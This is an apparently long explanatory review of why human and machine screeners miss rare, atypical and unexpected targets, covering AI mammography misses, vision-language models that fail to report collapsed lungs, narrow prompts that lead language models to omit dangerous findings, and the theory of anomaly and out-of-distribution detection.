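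The missed cancers tended to be small and low-grade, with less abnormal-looking cells, and occurred more often in younger women. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, reports that 59% of the missed cancers were in dense breasts, where normal tissue can obscure a tumour, and that 23% were in "non-mammary zones", outside the areas where breast cancers usually appear. The software's miss rate in dense breasts cannot be calculated from these percentages alone, because it also depends on how many cancers the software detected in dense breasts.

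A common kind of target can be the hardest to detect. AuntMinnie's *Particular breast cancer features contribute to AI mammography misses* lists the three subtypes that the researchers compared, which differ in the molecules that tumour cells carry: hormone receptor-positive, HER2-enriched and triple-negative. The software's miss rate was highest for hormone receptor-positive cancers, which account for about 70% of all breast cancers, and lowest for HER2-enriched cancers. Song attributes this to HER2-positive tumours often having calcium deposits that show up well on a mammogram, while hormone receptor-positive tumours tend to leave subtler signs. A shortage of training examples cannot explain this pattern unless the vendor trained the software on a very unusual mix of cancers.

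According to Breast360's *Study Identifies Factors that Lead to AI-missed Breast Cancers*, radiologists judged 95 of the 154 cancers that the AI missed to be actionable, meaning that the image showed enough to justify action. These 95 were about 9% of all the cancers in the study. The other 59 would probably have been hard for anyone to detect. Radiologists had also missed about a third of the 154.

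Invasive lobular cancer is a useful comparison because it grows in lines, which makes it hard for people to see on a mammogram. It makes up 10% to 15% of breast cancers. MedImaging International's *AI Detection Tool Improves Identification of Lobular Breast Cancer* (2026) describes a study in which researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital ran Hologic's software on 239 such cases. The software marked the correct location in close to 90% of them. Forty-four of the patients had been diagnosed within a year of a screening that radiologists had read as negative, and the software found 43% of those cancers, or about 19.

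This result is evidence against the assumption that software will struggle with every type of cancer that people struggle with. A pattern that occurs in one in eight or ten breast cancers may be common enough for software to learn, however faint it looks to a radiologist. But the result doesn't show that the software is better at detecting lobular cancer than other types. Routine screening had already caught 195 of the 239 cancers, so most were visible enough for a person to find. The study also has no data on false alarms, and a system that marks many places on every image would do well on a collection made up entirely of cancers. Comparing the 90% with the 86% in the Korean study doesn't show which product is better, because both the software and the cancers were different.

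### When the best average is the wrong choice

Combining different diagnoses in a single score can be even more misleading than combining subtypes. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models* (Kale and Bajwa, 2026) tested small open models on 6,048 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, with 432 positive and 432 negative cases for each of seven findings. The table gives the results for atelectasis, in which part of a lung has lost its air, and pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around a lung and the lung collapses.

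| Model | Overall accuracy | Atelectasis found | Pneumothorax found |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 69.8% | 94.7% | 37.7% |
| Lingshu-7B | 62.0% | 63.2% | 67.1% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 53.4% | 48.4% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.8% | 1.9% | 0% |

A hospital that chose the most accurate model would choose MedGemma, which missed 62% of the collapsed lungs, compared with 33% for the runner-up. MedGemma's sensitivity for atelectasis is also less impressive than it looks, because the model wrongly reported the condition in about 68% of the X-rays without it. Sensitivity for any kind of target is therefore of little use without the specificity for the same kind.

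The two models that found no cases of pneumothorax (collapsed lung) are the most striking result, but they are a weaker example of an average hiding a failure, because their overall accuracy was also poor. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%, so their scores of 53% and 52% were already a reason not to buy them. A version of Qwen with ten times as many parameters still found only 4% of the cases.

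Rarity in the test cannot explain the failure, since "yes" was the right answer to half of the pneumothorax questions. The failing models also found none of 432 cases, including the 144 largest, in a second collection where radiologists had outlined each collapse. Yet the models' internal activity contained some of the information needed to detect a collapse. A simple classifier that Kale and Bajwa trained on this activity ranked a random positive case from the second collection above a random negative one 72% to 75% of the time. Part of the failure therefore resembles a decision criterion too strict for any case to meet. The models' written explanations gave no warning of the failure, because they named the signs of a collapsed lung and confidently stated that those signs were absent.

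The cause is unknown. HuatuoGPT-Vision and Lingshu both started from the same Qwen model and received further medical training, but only Lingshu learned to report pneumothorax. Larger and newer systems may not have this gap, but they could have others that an overall score would not reveal.

### Rare in the world or rare in the training data

A radiologist's experience roughly reflects the cases they see at work, but a general AI model's training depends on what people have photographed, written about and posted online. Thousands of scientists use laboratory pipettes every day, yet hardly anyone publishes pictures of them, while some uncommon diseases have a large literature.

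*When Does Supervised Training Pay Off?* (Al-Hamadani, 2025) reports a test with 500 pictures of 50 kinds of product. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 located 79% and 82% of consumer products with millions of pictures online, such as wireless earbuds, but only 30% and 32% of specialised equipment, such as pipettes and industrial metal printers. A conventional detector, which can report only the categories it was trained on, found none of the 500 products. The exact figures are unreliable, because Gemini's results for the separate product groups add up to about 300 correct answers, while the paper gives a total of 262. The paper also dates the tests to October 2024, before Gemini 2.5 Flash existed. It is plausible that the models do worse on specialised equipment, but this paper cannot establish by how much.

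Rare diseases provide better evidence, although the task is diagnosis rather than screening. In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave language models the recorded findings (such as seizures or short stature) of 2,000 real patients and asked for a ranked list of possible diseases. They compared "ultra-rare" diseases, which affect fewer than one person in 100,000, with less rare ones. Seven of the eight small open models put the right disease first in 33% to 41% of the less rare cases, but in only 1% to 5% of the ultra-rare ones. The eighth did badly on both. The largest models in the study, from the DeepSeek-V4 family, scored 41% to 50% on the less rare cases and 16% to 22% on the ultra-rare ones.

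A much simpler program, which matches findings against a database of disease profiles, correctly diagnosed 26% of the ultra-rare cases from the same findings, compared with 31% of the less rare cases. However, the profiles and the patient records often came from the same publications. Under the strictest correction for this overlap, the program's score on ultra-rare diseases falls to 5%, so it may be no better than the DeepSeek models.

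Much of the gap in the small models' accuracy between less rare and ultra-rare diseases came from a few well-known diseases that the models identified accurately. One of these, neurofibromatosis type 1, accounted for 405 of the 1,167 less rare cases in the full collection. When Jiang and colleagues gave each disease equal weight, rather than each patient, the models' accuracy on less rare diseases dropped from around 40% to around 10%. Their accuracy on less rare diseases was then two to six times their accuracy on ultra-rare ones, down from nine to 25 times.

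It is unclear whether the rest of the gap arises because the diseases are rare among patients or because they are rare in the models' training text, since more is also written about common diseases. Another 2026 study, by Chen and colleagues, found no decline in accuracy as diseases became rarer, and linked the differences in accuracy to how often medical papers mention each disease. Jiang and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by comparing diseases with equal numbers of patient records in their collection, and 95% of the gap between diseases remained. But the number of records is only a proxy for how much of a model's training text covers a disease, and matching the diseases more closely left only 13 pairs.

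If thin coverage in the training text causes the errors, developers can add material on neglected diseases or give the model access to a database. Neither would help as much if ultra-rare diseases are harder to distinguish using the recorded findings. A hospital cannot predict a general model's weak spots from its own patient statistics, because few people may have written about a disease that its doctors see every month.

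## Unexpected targets: what nobody asked the searcher to report

An unexpected target, unlike an atypical one, doesn't belong to any category that the screener is looking for, and people can miss it even when it is large, clear and familiar. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, which Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, define as failing to notice a fully visible but unexpected object while attending to something else. In one study they describe, about 58% of police trainees and a third of experienced officers failed to notice a gun in plain view on a car's dashboard during a simulated traffic stop.

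The definition excludes several other kinds of miss. The object must be easy to see, so some experiments end with a trial in which people only have to look for it. Anyone who still misses it may have poor eyesight. The object must also be unexpected. A baggage screener who misses a rare pistol knows that pistols are possible and gives them some attention, so that miss belongs with the prevalence effect. People must also be able to recognise the object once they attend to it, which is not always true of atypical targets such as the old flip phone. The need for surprise makes the research slow, because participants who have been asked about a gorilla will watch for another unexpected object, so each provides only one measurement.

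What people are looking for strongly affects what they miss. In one experiment in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025), people counted how often squares of one colour bounced off the edges of a frame, while ignoring squares of another colour. An extra shape then crossed the screen for five seconds. People missed it 29% of the time when it had the colour they were counting and 87% when it had the colour they were ignoring. Hults and colleagues suggest that, similarly, a radiologist searching for something light on an X-ray may be more likely to overlook an unexpected dark abnormality than a light one. A specific question can also narrow what people notice in data. In an experiment by Yanai and Lercher, described in *Your AI can't see gorillas* (2025), students who had a hypothesis to test were much less likely to notice a gorilla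 in a plot of their data than students who explored the data freely.

### From a gorilla to a breast tumour

In 2013, Drew, Võ and Wolfe put a matchbook-sized picture of a gorilla into a chest CT scan and asked 24 radiologists to search for lung nodules, small growths that can be an early sign of cancer. Twenty of them (83%) did not report the gorilla, and many of them had looked directly at it.

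*The invisible breast cancer* (Williams, Carrigan and colleagues, 2021) used real disease instead of a gorilla. Fifty radiologists, half of them still in training, marked nodules of at least 3 millimetres in a series of chest scans. The last scan also showed enlarged lymph nodes and a breast mass 9.1 centimetres across, about 30 times the size of the smallest nodules. When asked directly afterwards, 33 radiologists (66%) said that the scan showed no signs of breast cancer, and 15 (30%) said that it showed no enlarged lymph nodes. When 30 other radiologists viewed the same scan and ticked the abnormalities they saw on a list, only one missed the mass and three missed the nodes.

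The second group had some help because the list included a breast mass and they viewed two scans rather than seven. Their result shows that the mass was easy to see for anyone with a reason to look, but not how many radiologists would find it in a routine reading. In the first group, two of the 17 who reported the mass had also denied noticing any other medical finding, so direct questioning may have prompted their answer. Without them, the miss rate would be 70%.

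Experience did not help much, if at all. Years in the job, skill at finding nodules and a specialty in chest imaging did not predict who would see the mass. Other evidence on expertise is mixed. The experienced police officers did better than the trainees, but *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* found that expertise can make inattentional blindness worse. Hults and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 38 articles in which standard tests of cognitive ability hardly predicted who would notice an unexpected object, so an employer can't solve the problem by hiring people who score well on such tests. Hults and colleagues suggest a further review by someone with a different task, for whom the object might be relevant.

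In a study of brain scans from 60 patients with known lesions, neuroradiologists doing a routine reading missed lesions in 21 patients. Two radiologists told to look for that kind of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 patients. Hults and colleagues warn that many such medical studies do not meet the strict definition of inattentional blindness, because doctors usually know that other abnormalities might be present. The patient suffers the same harm either way, but the cause of the miss affects which remedy is likely to work.

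### A laboratory model of incidental findings

An "incidental finding" is something that may matter clinically but was not the main object of the search. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* points out that radiologists train to detect such findings. Most, however, turn out to be harmless. Wolfe and colleagues cite a study of head scans from 5,800 people, about 10% of whom had a possible incidental finding. Doctors followed up about 3%, and most of those had no direct clinical consequences. Reporting everything would therefore cause a lot of needless worry and testing.

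Since researchers can't experiment freely on patients, Wolfe and colleagues built a laboratory version called mixed hybrid search. Volunteers memorised three specific pictures, such as a particular rabbit, and three broad categories, such as furniture. They then searched displays of 4 to 16 objects for any of the six. Half the displays contained a target. The specific pictures stand for the disease the doctor suspects, and the categories for the less clearly defined findings a radiologist should also report.

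| Frequency of the two kinds of target | Specific targets missed | Category targets missed |
|---|---|---|
| Equally common | 9% | 27% |
| Category targets a quarter as common as specific ones | 5% | 38% |
| Category targets four times as common as specific ones | 17% | 14% |

Rarity made the problem worse, but people missed three times as many category targets as specific ones even when the two kinds were equally common. Wolfe and colleagues think people find the specific targets quickly and learn to stop searching at a time that suits those targets. This stopping point is the quitting threshold from research on rare targets. Finding a specific target did not make people more likely to miss a category target in the same display, so these errors differ from subsequent search misses.

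Nartker, Alaoui-Soce and Wolfe (2020), in *Visual search errors are persistent in a laboratory analog*, then tested three remedies, with category targets appearing a quarter as often as specific ones. The first was a reminder every ten displays, in which a red box marked one object and people said whether it was a target. The reminder did not help, and people still missed about 30% of category targets, or 26% when they had only one category to remember. Yet they judged the boxed objects correctly 98% of the time, so they had neither forgotten nor misunderstood the categories.

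The second remedy was to ask about specific targets and then, with the display still visible, about category targets. People missed 35% of the category targets. They spent a little over two seconds on the first question but only about one on the second, which suggests that the second search was cursory. When a checklist made them answer yes or no for each of the six targets, they missed only about 18% of category targets, but each display took them around 8.5 seconds. A checklist of everything that could be wrong in an abdomen would be far too long to use. These experiments also had only about a dozen volunteers each, none of whom looked at medical images.

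### Screens with a fixed list of answers

A conventional image classifier is more limited than any radiologist because it can report only the outputs its developers chose before training it. A nodule detector that processed the scan with the breast mass might find all 11 nodules but could not report the mass.

The classifier's confidence may not reveal the problem either. Many classifiers convert a raw score, s, for each category into a probability:

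probability of a category = e^(s for that category) / sum of e^(s) over every category on the list

Suppose a baggage classifier has three categories, "harmless", "gun" and "knife", and gives a bag raw scores of 2, −1 and −1. The softmax formula, which converts scores into probabilities, gives "harmless" a probability of 91%. A bag containing a strange device might score 10 points lower in every category, at −8, −11 and −11. The probability of "harmless" would still be 91%, because the formula depends only on the differences between the scores. The probabilities of the three categories always add up to 100%, so the classifier cannot report "none of these".

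Developers can avoid this by giving each finding its own yes-or-no score, but an unexpected target may then score low on every finding, as a healthy patient does. An "other" category requires training examples, and nobody can collect examples of things that nobody has thought of. Some developers try to get around this by training detectors only on normal cases. A fixed list is useful, however, because a hospital can read it before buying the system and know what to check by other means.

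### Language models with a narrow task

A language model has no such list and can report anything it can put into words. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, tested whether a narrow request would still limit what a model reports. Shin combined eight descriptions of a lung nodule with eight unrelated but dangerous findings, such as a collapsed lung under pressure or signs of a perforated gut, to make 64 written scenarios. In June 2026, four models received each scenario under three different instructions. An open instruction asked for all clinically significant findings, a focused one asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, and a strict one told the model to report only the nodule and mention nothing else.

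The models reported the dangerous finding nearly 100% of the time with the open instruction and never with the strict one. With the focused instruction, which is closest to an ordinary request, the rate ranged from 8% to 53%.

Shin also ran an image test modelled on the gorilla experiments. It used four versions of each of 12 chest images, with a small yellow star or a faint disc added on the left or right, making 48 images in total. The models' task was either to count pairs of ribs or to describe everything visible, including anything unexpected or artificial.

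| Model | Dangerous finding reported in a nodule work-up | Star reported while counting ribs | Star reported in an open description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% | 0% | 96% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 0% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% | 54% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% | 50% | 79% |

Part of the difference in the image test probably arose because the open instruction, which mentioned artificial objects, loosened the models' criterion for reporting one. Under that instruction, GPT-4o reported an artificial object in 36% of the images that had none, while no model did so when counting ribs. All four models could still tell images with an added object from those without one (d′ between 1.4 and 2.3).

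Shin gave 24 of the written scenarios to three larger models. GPT-5 never reported the dangerous finding under either narrow instruction, but it returned so many empty responses that only nine comparisons were usable for the focused instruction. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported it at most 9% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 reported it in 83% to 96% of cases, and still in 96% when the prompt warned that mentioning anything else would count as a failure. A narrow request therefore doesn't always cause the omission. Shin suggests that companies may differ in how much their training emphasizes following instructions versus reporting dangers.

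Answer length also mattered. When Shin asked a single narrow question about the nodule, responses averaged 189 characters and hardly ever included the dangerous finding. With three questions, they averaged 1,046 characters, and Claude Haiku 4.5's responses included the finding 88% of the time, though the GPT models' responses still never did. Responses were also less likely to leave out more obvious dangers. In driving scenarios with hazards such as a child entering the road, responses to a question about only the car in front included the hazard 58% to 97% of the time.

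The exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern. Two small language models that were also test subjects judged the responses, and Shin only spot-checked their decisions. In the main tests, these judges saw only the first 1,500 characters of each response, so they could have missed a warning at the end of a long one. When Shin repeated the nodule requests three weeks later and had the judges read the full responses, the two GPT models reported the finding in 19% to 20% of cases, about twice the original rate. There were only 12 images, including two duplicates, an anatomical drawing and a photograph of equipment. Leaving these out did not change the direction of any result. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the study and may behave differently.

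### A second, open-ended reviewer

Shin also tested a remedy on the same 24 scenarios. In each, GPT-4o mini wrote a report on the nodule that omitted the dangerous finding. Shin then gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the report and the original description and told it to flag any critical finding the report had left out. It caught all 24 omissions. On 24 matching scenarios with no dangerous finding, it raised three false alerts, one about the advice on the nodule and two about missing statements that something was normal or stable.

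The result is promising, but the test was easier than the real task because the original description stated the dangerous finding in words. The reviewer only had to notice that the report did not mention it. The sample is also too small to rule out occasional failures, since a reviewer that missed one omission in ten would still have an 8% chance of catching all 24. The experiment also does not show that a second model is necessary. The four models in the main test reported nearly every dangerous finding when the first request was open-ended, so a hospital might get the same benefit by asking for the nodule work-up and any other serious findings in one prompt. Shin did not compare the two approaches.

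The false alerts could matter more in practice. If the first report left out a serious finding in 1% of scans, even a reviewer of this kind that caught every omission would be right in only about 7% of its alerts, and a doctor would have to check every alert.

### Is the model only following instructions?

A model that is asked about a nodule and writes about it has arguably done its job. Shin replies that the same is true of people in the gorilla experiments, who miss the gorilla because they were told to count passes. On this view, instructions narrow attention in both cases, so instruction-following is not a rival explanation to inattentional blindness. Shin adds that the open instruction proves the model could report the finding.

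This is convincing as an argument about safety. A radiologist who saw a collapsed lung but reported only the nodule could not defend the omission by saying that the referral asked only about nodules. A hospital that relies on the model also needs to know that the model omits such findings, whatever the cause.

But the reply does not show that the models were blind to anything. In the human experiments, participants say they did not notice the object when asked afterwards. Williams and colleagues asked specifically about breast cancer, and two-thirds of the radiologists still denied seeing any signs of it. Shin's models were never asked such a question after the narrow task, because the open instruction was a separate request. A person who saw the gorilla but was asked only for the number of passes would look just like GPT-4o in this experiment. Results under the strict instruction are the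 weakest evidence, because the models were explicitly told to report nothing else.

Some of Shin's results suggest that the models had the information and left it out, since longer answers often included the finding. Claude Opus 4.8 introduced one such finding as "a critical finding that I can't ethically ignore despite the nodule-only request". Shin accepts much of this, and attributes the effect to the task limiting what a model reports rather than to a human-like limit on perception. The failure is real, but this explanation makes "inattentional" a misleading name for it.

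A fairer comparison would give people and models the same material and then ask them the same questions. In *Don't blink*, Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021) had doctors interpret four written radiology reports, one of which contained either a misplaced medical finding or a quotation from the television show *Doctor Who*. Researchers could easily give those reports to a language model.

### Telling "did not see" from "did not say"

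People who say they didn't notice something may still have seen it. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues tested this with more than 25,000 people online. In their first experiment, people judged which arm of a briefly shown cross was longer, and on the fourth trial a red line appeared at one side. About 29% said they had noticed nothing unusual. The researchers then told them about the line and asked which side it had been on. Of this group, 64% answered correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. We would expect that result if roughly a quarter of them knew the answer and the rest guessed.

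People were also cautious about saying yes. In the last experiment, a brightly coloured shape crossed some people's screens for five seconds while they counted bounces. Of those shown the shape, 71% said they had noticed something, as did 7% of those not shown it. These rates imply a criterion of 0.45, meaning that people leaned somewhat toward answering no. Some apparent blindness is therefore reluctance to report a weak impression. But those who denied noticing the shape knew very little about it. Their d′ was 0.12 for its colour and 0.23 for its form, equivalent to about 52% and 55% correct on a two-way choice. Pressing a radiologist who says she saw nothing else would probably recover few of the missed findings.

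The simplest check for a language model is to ask a follow-up question. Posit (2026), a company that makes data-analysis software, did this in a test called bluffbench2. A model working as a data assistant drew a plot that contained a subtle fault, such as readings from a stuck sensor. It earned a full point for mentioning the fault unprompted and half a point for mentioning it only when the user asked what the plot showed.

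The best models, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 16%. Even if they earned all of this in half points, they missed at least 68% of the faults after the question. Because the models reliably mentioned more obvious versions of the faults, Posit concludes that they mostly could not see the subtler ones. In Shin's result, by contrast, a more open request was enough to bring out nearly every finding. An operator who sees a model miss something therefore needs to know whether the model could not make out the target or the request was too narrow, since a broader prompt will do little in the first case.

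A correct answer to a follow-up question means something different when it comes from a model rather than a person. People must answer from memory, because the gorilla has left the screen by the time anyone asks about it. A model usually still has the image and can process it again to answer the new question. Its correct answer shows that it can find the target when asked, but not that it detected the target during the original task.

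To find out, researchers would have to record the model's internal activity during the narrow task and test whether a simple classifier can detect the target from it. Kale and Bajwa did something similar for collapsed lungs, and found information in the models' internal activity that their answers did not reflect. The same method would work on a classifier with a fixed list, although its developers would still have to add an output before it could report the target. Researchers should also run the test with the target removed, because a model may not be using the image at all. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a survey of research on models that combine language with other inputs, reports that vision-language models tend to neglect the image when answering questions, and that some of their answers stay the same even when the image is completely blurred.

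## Detectors that learn only what is normal

An anomaly detector learns only from normal cases, so in principle it can catch targets nobody anticipated. Factories, hospitals and network operators also have plenty of normal cases to train it on. But the detector needs a numerical measure of how far a case departs from normal, and every such measure misses some targets that a person would find obvious.

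### From normal examples to an alarm

A distance-based detector compares each new case with stored normal ones. Rashidi (2026), in *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, used a simple version on surveillance video. A general-purpose neural network turns each frame into a list of numbers, and the program finds the five normal training frames whose numbers are most similar. The score is then

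anomaly score = 1 − average similarity to the five nearest normal frames

Suppose a frame of people walking has similarities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.92 to its nearest neighbours. The average is 0.96, so the score is 1 − 0.96 = 0.04. A frame with a cyclist might have similarities averaging 0.80, for a score of 0.20. The survey *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection* (2022) describes a variant called Deep SVDD, which trains a network to place all normal cases near one central point and scores each case by its distance from that point.

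A reconstruction-based detector compresses each case and then rebuilds it. Because it is trained only on normal cases, it should rebuild those well and others badly, and the score is the size of the error. For example, if a pump's temperature reading is normally twice its pressure reading, the detector can store one number and rebuild both. It rebuilds a pressure of 10 and a temperature of 20 perfectly. For readings of 10 and 40, the closest pair it can produce is 18 and 36, so the squared error is 8² + 4² = 80. But it would also rebuild readings of 300 and 600 perfectly, even if the pump had never run above 50, because they follow the usual pattern.

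A density-based detector estimates how densely normal cases cluster around each possible value. It usually scores a case by the negative logarithm of that density, so cases in sparse regions score high.

All three kinds of detector need a threshold, which developers can set from the scores of normal cases, as Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) explain in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*. If developers hold back 1,000 normal cases from training and flag anything at or above the 50th-highest score, the false alarm rate will be about 5%. They can't tell from this how many targets the detector will miss, because the calculation includes no targets.

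### Changing the scale changes what looks rare

Density is the share of cases per unit of measurement, so it depends on the unit. Suppose a camera times people crossing a 100-metre courtyard, and the times are evenly spread within each group below.

| Group | Share of people | Crossing time | Speed | Density per second | Density per metre per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walkers | 90% | 50–100 s | 1–2 m/s | 1.8% | 90% |
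| Cyclists | 5% | 10–20 s | 5–10 m/s | 0.5% | 1% |
| Loiterers | 5% | 200–1,000 s | 0.1–0.5 m/s | 0.006% | 12.5% |

A detector that flags the 5% of people in the sparsest regions of the data will flag every loiterer if it uses times and every cyclist if it uses speeds. Yet the two measures carry the same information, since anyone who knows the time can calculate the speed.

The general rule is

density on the new scale = density on the old scale / rate at which the new measure changes with the old one

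where the rate is taken without its sign. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, used this rule to prove that a suitable reversible change of scale can put cases in almost any order of density, or make them all equally dense. More data would not help, because the result holds even for a detector that knows the true density exactly.

In one example, nearly all of an image's 15,625 pixels are shades of black, about 16 are white and one or two are a particular dark grey. A person would pick out the white pixels, but a density-based detector flags only the grey. The white pixels are almost identical to each other, while the black ones spread over a range of colours with 1,000 times the volume. Black and white therefore both have a density of about 0.001, compared with 0.0001 for the dark grey, so the detector treats white as no more unusual than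 black.

Developers often inherit a misleading scale from a camera's settings or an image format. Le Lan and Dinh discuss one remedy, which is to divide the density of normal cases by the density expected of anomalies so that the units cancel. This is the inverse of the likelihood ratio in signal detection theory, and it requires a guess about what the targets look like. Using the density of normal cases alone also involves a guess, because it amounts to assuming that targets are equally likely everywhere on whatever scale the developer used.

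### The most probable case may never occur

Density causes a further problem when each case consists of many measurements, as an image does. For example, a case might consist of 1,000 independent measurements, each following a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The densest point is the origin, where every measurement is 0. A case's squared distance from the origin is the sum of 1,000 squares that average 1 each, so it is usually close to 1,000. Typical cases therefore lie about √1,000, or 31.6, units from the origin, and nearly all lie between 29 and 34.

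The density at the origin is e^500 times the density at a typical case, a number with more than 200 digits. Cases still almost never fall near the origin because the region around it has so little volume. In 1,000 dimensions, doubling the radius of a sphere multiplies its volume by 2^1,000, and this growth in volume outweighs the fall in density until the radius reaches about 31.6.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, give the example of images that vary in this way around a uniform mid-grey. The all-grey image is the most probable single image, but samples from the distribution never look like it. A detector that flags only low-density images would rate a blank grey frame as normal, even if something was covering the camera's lens.

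Trained models make similar mistakes. Nalisnick and colleagues report that models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles assign higher densities to pictures of house numbers than to their own training images. They propose flagging cases whose log-density is unusually far from the average in either direction. In the bell-curve example, this catches the origin, which is about 22 standard deviations from the average log-density. But it would miss a case with one measurement at 31.6 and the other 999 at 0, because that case has a typical density. On real images, the test detected several of the sets that density alone had missed, though the results varied a lot between models.

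Researchers disagree about whether this geometry explains the house-number result. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, argue that it does not. They reason that a collection of animal and vehicle photographs would not include a house number, however large it grew, so a correct model would give house numbers a density of zero. On this view, the models have estimated the density badly. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even the slightest random noise in the pixels makes every image possible in principle. The dispute matters because better models would fix an estimation error but not a flaw in using density to detect unusual images.

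### When normal examples are enough

Researchers call a case out-of-distribution if it comes from a different source than the normal training cases. Zhang and colleagues proved that no detector is guaranteed to beat chance on single cases against every possible source. Suppose that staff use each of a building's 100 doors equally often, and an intruder always uses door 37. Under normal use, every door has a probability of 1 in 100, so a detector that scores entries by probability flags the intruder as often as it flags staff. The intruder's pattern would show up only across many entries, such as a week of records.

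The proof leaves open what a detector can do when the possible targets are restricted. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves that it is not enough to require every target to differ from every normal case. After any finite number of normal examples, a target could still lie arbitrarily close to one of them, and the detector cannot determine where the boundary between normal cases and targets lies.

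The result changes if every target is guaranteed to be at least a known distance from every normal case. Anything closer than that to a normal example must then be normal too. The detector can collect normal examples until nearly all normal cases are closer than that to at least one of them, and then flag everything else. If the normal cases also fit within a region of known size, developers can say in advance how many examples will be enough. Otherwise the detector will still collect enough eventually, but nobody can put a limit on how many it will need.

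Even a known limit may be impractical to use. Covering a range of 1 in steps of 0.1 takes 10 neighbourhoods for one measurement, 1,000 for three and 10 billion for ten. Real images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, which helps explain why detectors often work better than worst-case theory suggests.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) conclude in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that a system can learn to detect unfamiliar images when they differ clearly from normal ones in both content and style, but that developers should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere. These results suggest that detection is more promising for obvious anomalies, such as a car on a footpath, than for a tumour that closely resembles healthy tissue.

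Instead of building a separate detector, some developers use an ordinary classifier and treat unusual internal features or uncertain answers as signs of an unfamiliar case. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart and then showed it dogs. A distance score based on the network's features separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. The training task had not required the network to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat. Li and colleagues also found that using only the most relevant features improved such scores by more than 10 percentage points, but the relevant features were different for each kind of unfamiliar image. Choosing them therefore requires knowing the target in advance, and anomaly detection is meant to work without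 that knowledge.

### Unusual is not the same as harmful

Even a detector that measured departures from normal perfectly would flag many things that don't matter. The standard surveillance test sets count a bicycle on a pedestrian walkway or a person running as an anomaly, but Rashidi points out that neither is necessarily a threat. In *Domain anomaly detection in machine perception*, Kittler, Christmas and colleagues describe a system built to interpret singles tennis that is given a doubles match. Several of its models flag an anomaly, although nothing is wrong with the match.

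The opposite error occurs when the training data already contain the target. Ruff and colleagues give the example of a machine that has already begun to wear out, unnoticed, when engineers record its "normal" behaviour. Even a little contamination can cause this error. Rashidi's detector averages over the five nearest frames, so five frames of a theft in the training footage, or half a second at ten frames a second, could bring the score of a similar theft close to zero. An operator who trains the detector on last month's footage is therefore assuming that it contains no events like those the detector will later need to catch.

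Harmful events can also consist entirely of ordinary parts. Ruff and colleagues note that a freezing day is normal in Antarctica but not in the Amazon rainforest. A detector given only the temperature cannot tell the two apart. A man on a ladder at an office window is probably cleaning it at three in the afternoon, but not at three in the morning. A developer can add the time and place to the data, but must first decide which kinds of context might matter. Each added kind also leaves fewer normal examples for each combination of contexts.

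Kittler and colleagues suggest looking for disagreement between models. In speech recognition, one model identifies individual sounds and another checks whether they form a known word. If the first model has high confidence in the sounds but the second finds no match, the speaker has probably used a new word. If there is no match and the first model's confidence is low, the recording is probably noisy. A surveillance system could similarly compare a model that recognises objects with one that predicts which objects belong in a scene. This might catch the man on the ladder while ignoring a dirty lens, which would lower both models' confidence.

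### How well detectors do on video

Rashidi tested the nearest-neighbour detector on four public collections of surveillance footage, using four networks to represent the frames. The average AUROC was 0.704 when the normal examples came from the same collection as the test footage, and 0.499, no better than chance, when they came from another collection. A different scoring method gave almost the same result on the three collections where Rashidi tried it. DINOv2 had the highest average of the four networks when the collections matched and the lowest when they differed, apparently because it had learned the details of each scene.

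To catch 90% of the anomalous frames, the detector raised about 26,400 false alarms an hour on familiar footage and 32,500 on unfamiliar footage. These figures count each frame of a continuous false alarm separately, whereas a real system would merge those frames into one alarm. Merging would not make this detector usable. An hour at ten frames a second has 36,000 frames, so even on a familiar camera the alarm would be on for nearly three-quarters of an uneventful hour.

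The detector was deliberately simple, and reported AUROCs for specialised systems are often above 0.85 on familiar footage. Rashidi treats an unfamiliar camera as the realistic test. That test is too strict for a permanent installation, where the operator can record normal footage from each camera before switching the detector on. It is fair for a product meant to work without setup, or for a camera that has been moved.

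### Industrial defects and everyday oddities

Factory inspection suits anomaly detectors better because the products are nearly identical and the camera doesn't move. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Anomaly Detection and Localization* (2022) describes MVTec AD, a standard test set with 3,629 images of flawless objects and materials for training and 1,725 images, some flawless and some defective, for testing. Developers train a separate model for each of its 15 categories.

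The comparisons with people tested a different kind of system, general vision-language models that answer questions about images. In *MMAD* (2024), these models usually saw one flawless example beside the image in question. The best, GPT-4o, answered 74.9% of questions correctly. Five ordinary people scored about 4 percentage points higher, and three researchers in the field scored about 12 points higher. The human test used only 177 questions, so the 4-point lead could easily be due to chance. People did best on questions about defects. A small model in *AnomalyR1* (2025) later beat the experts on two kinds of question, both about the object itself rather than its defects.

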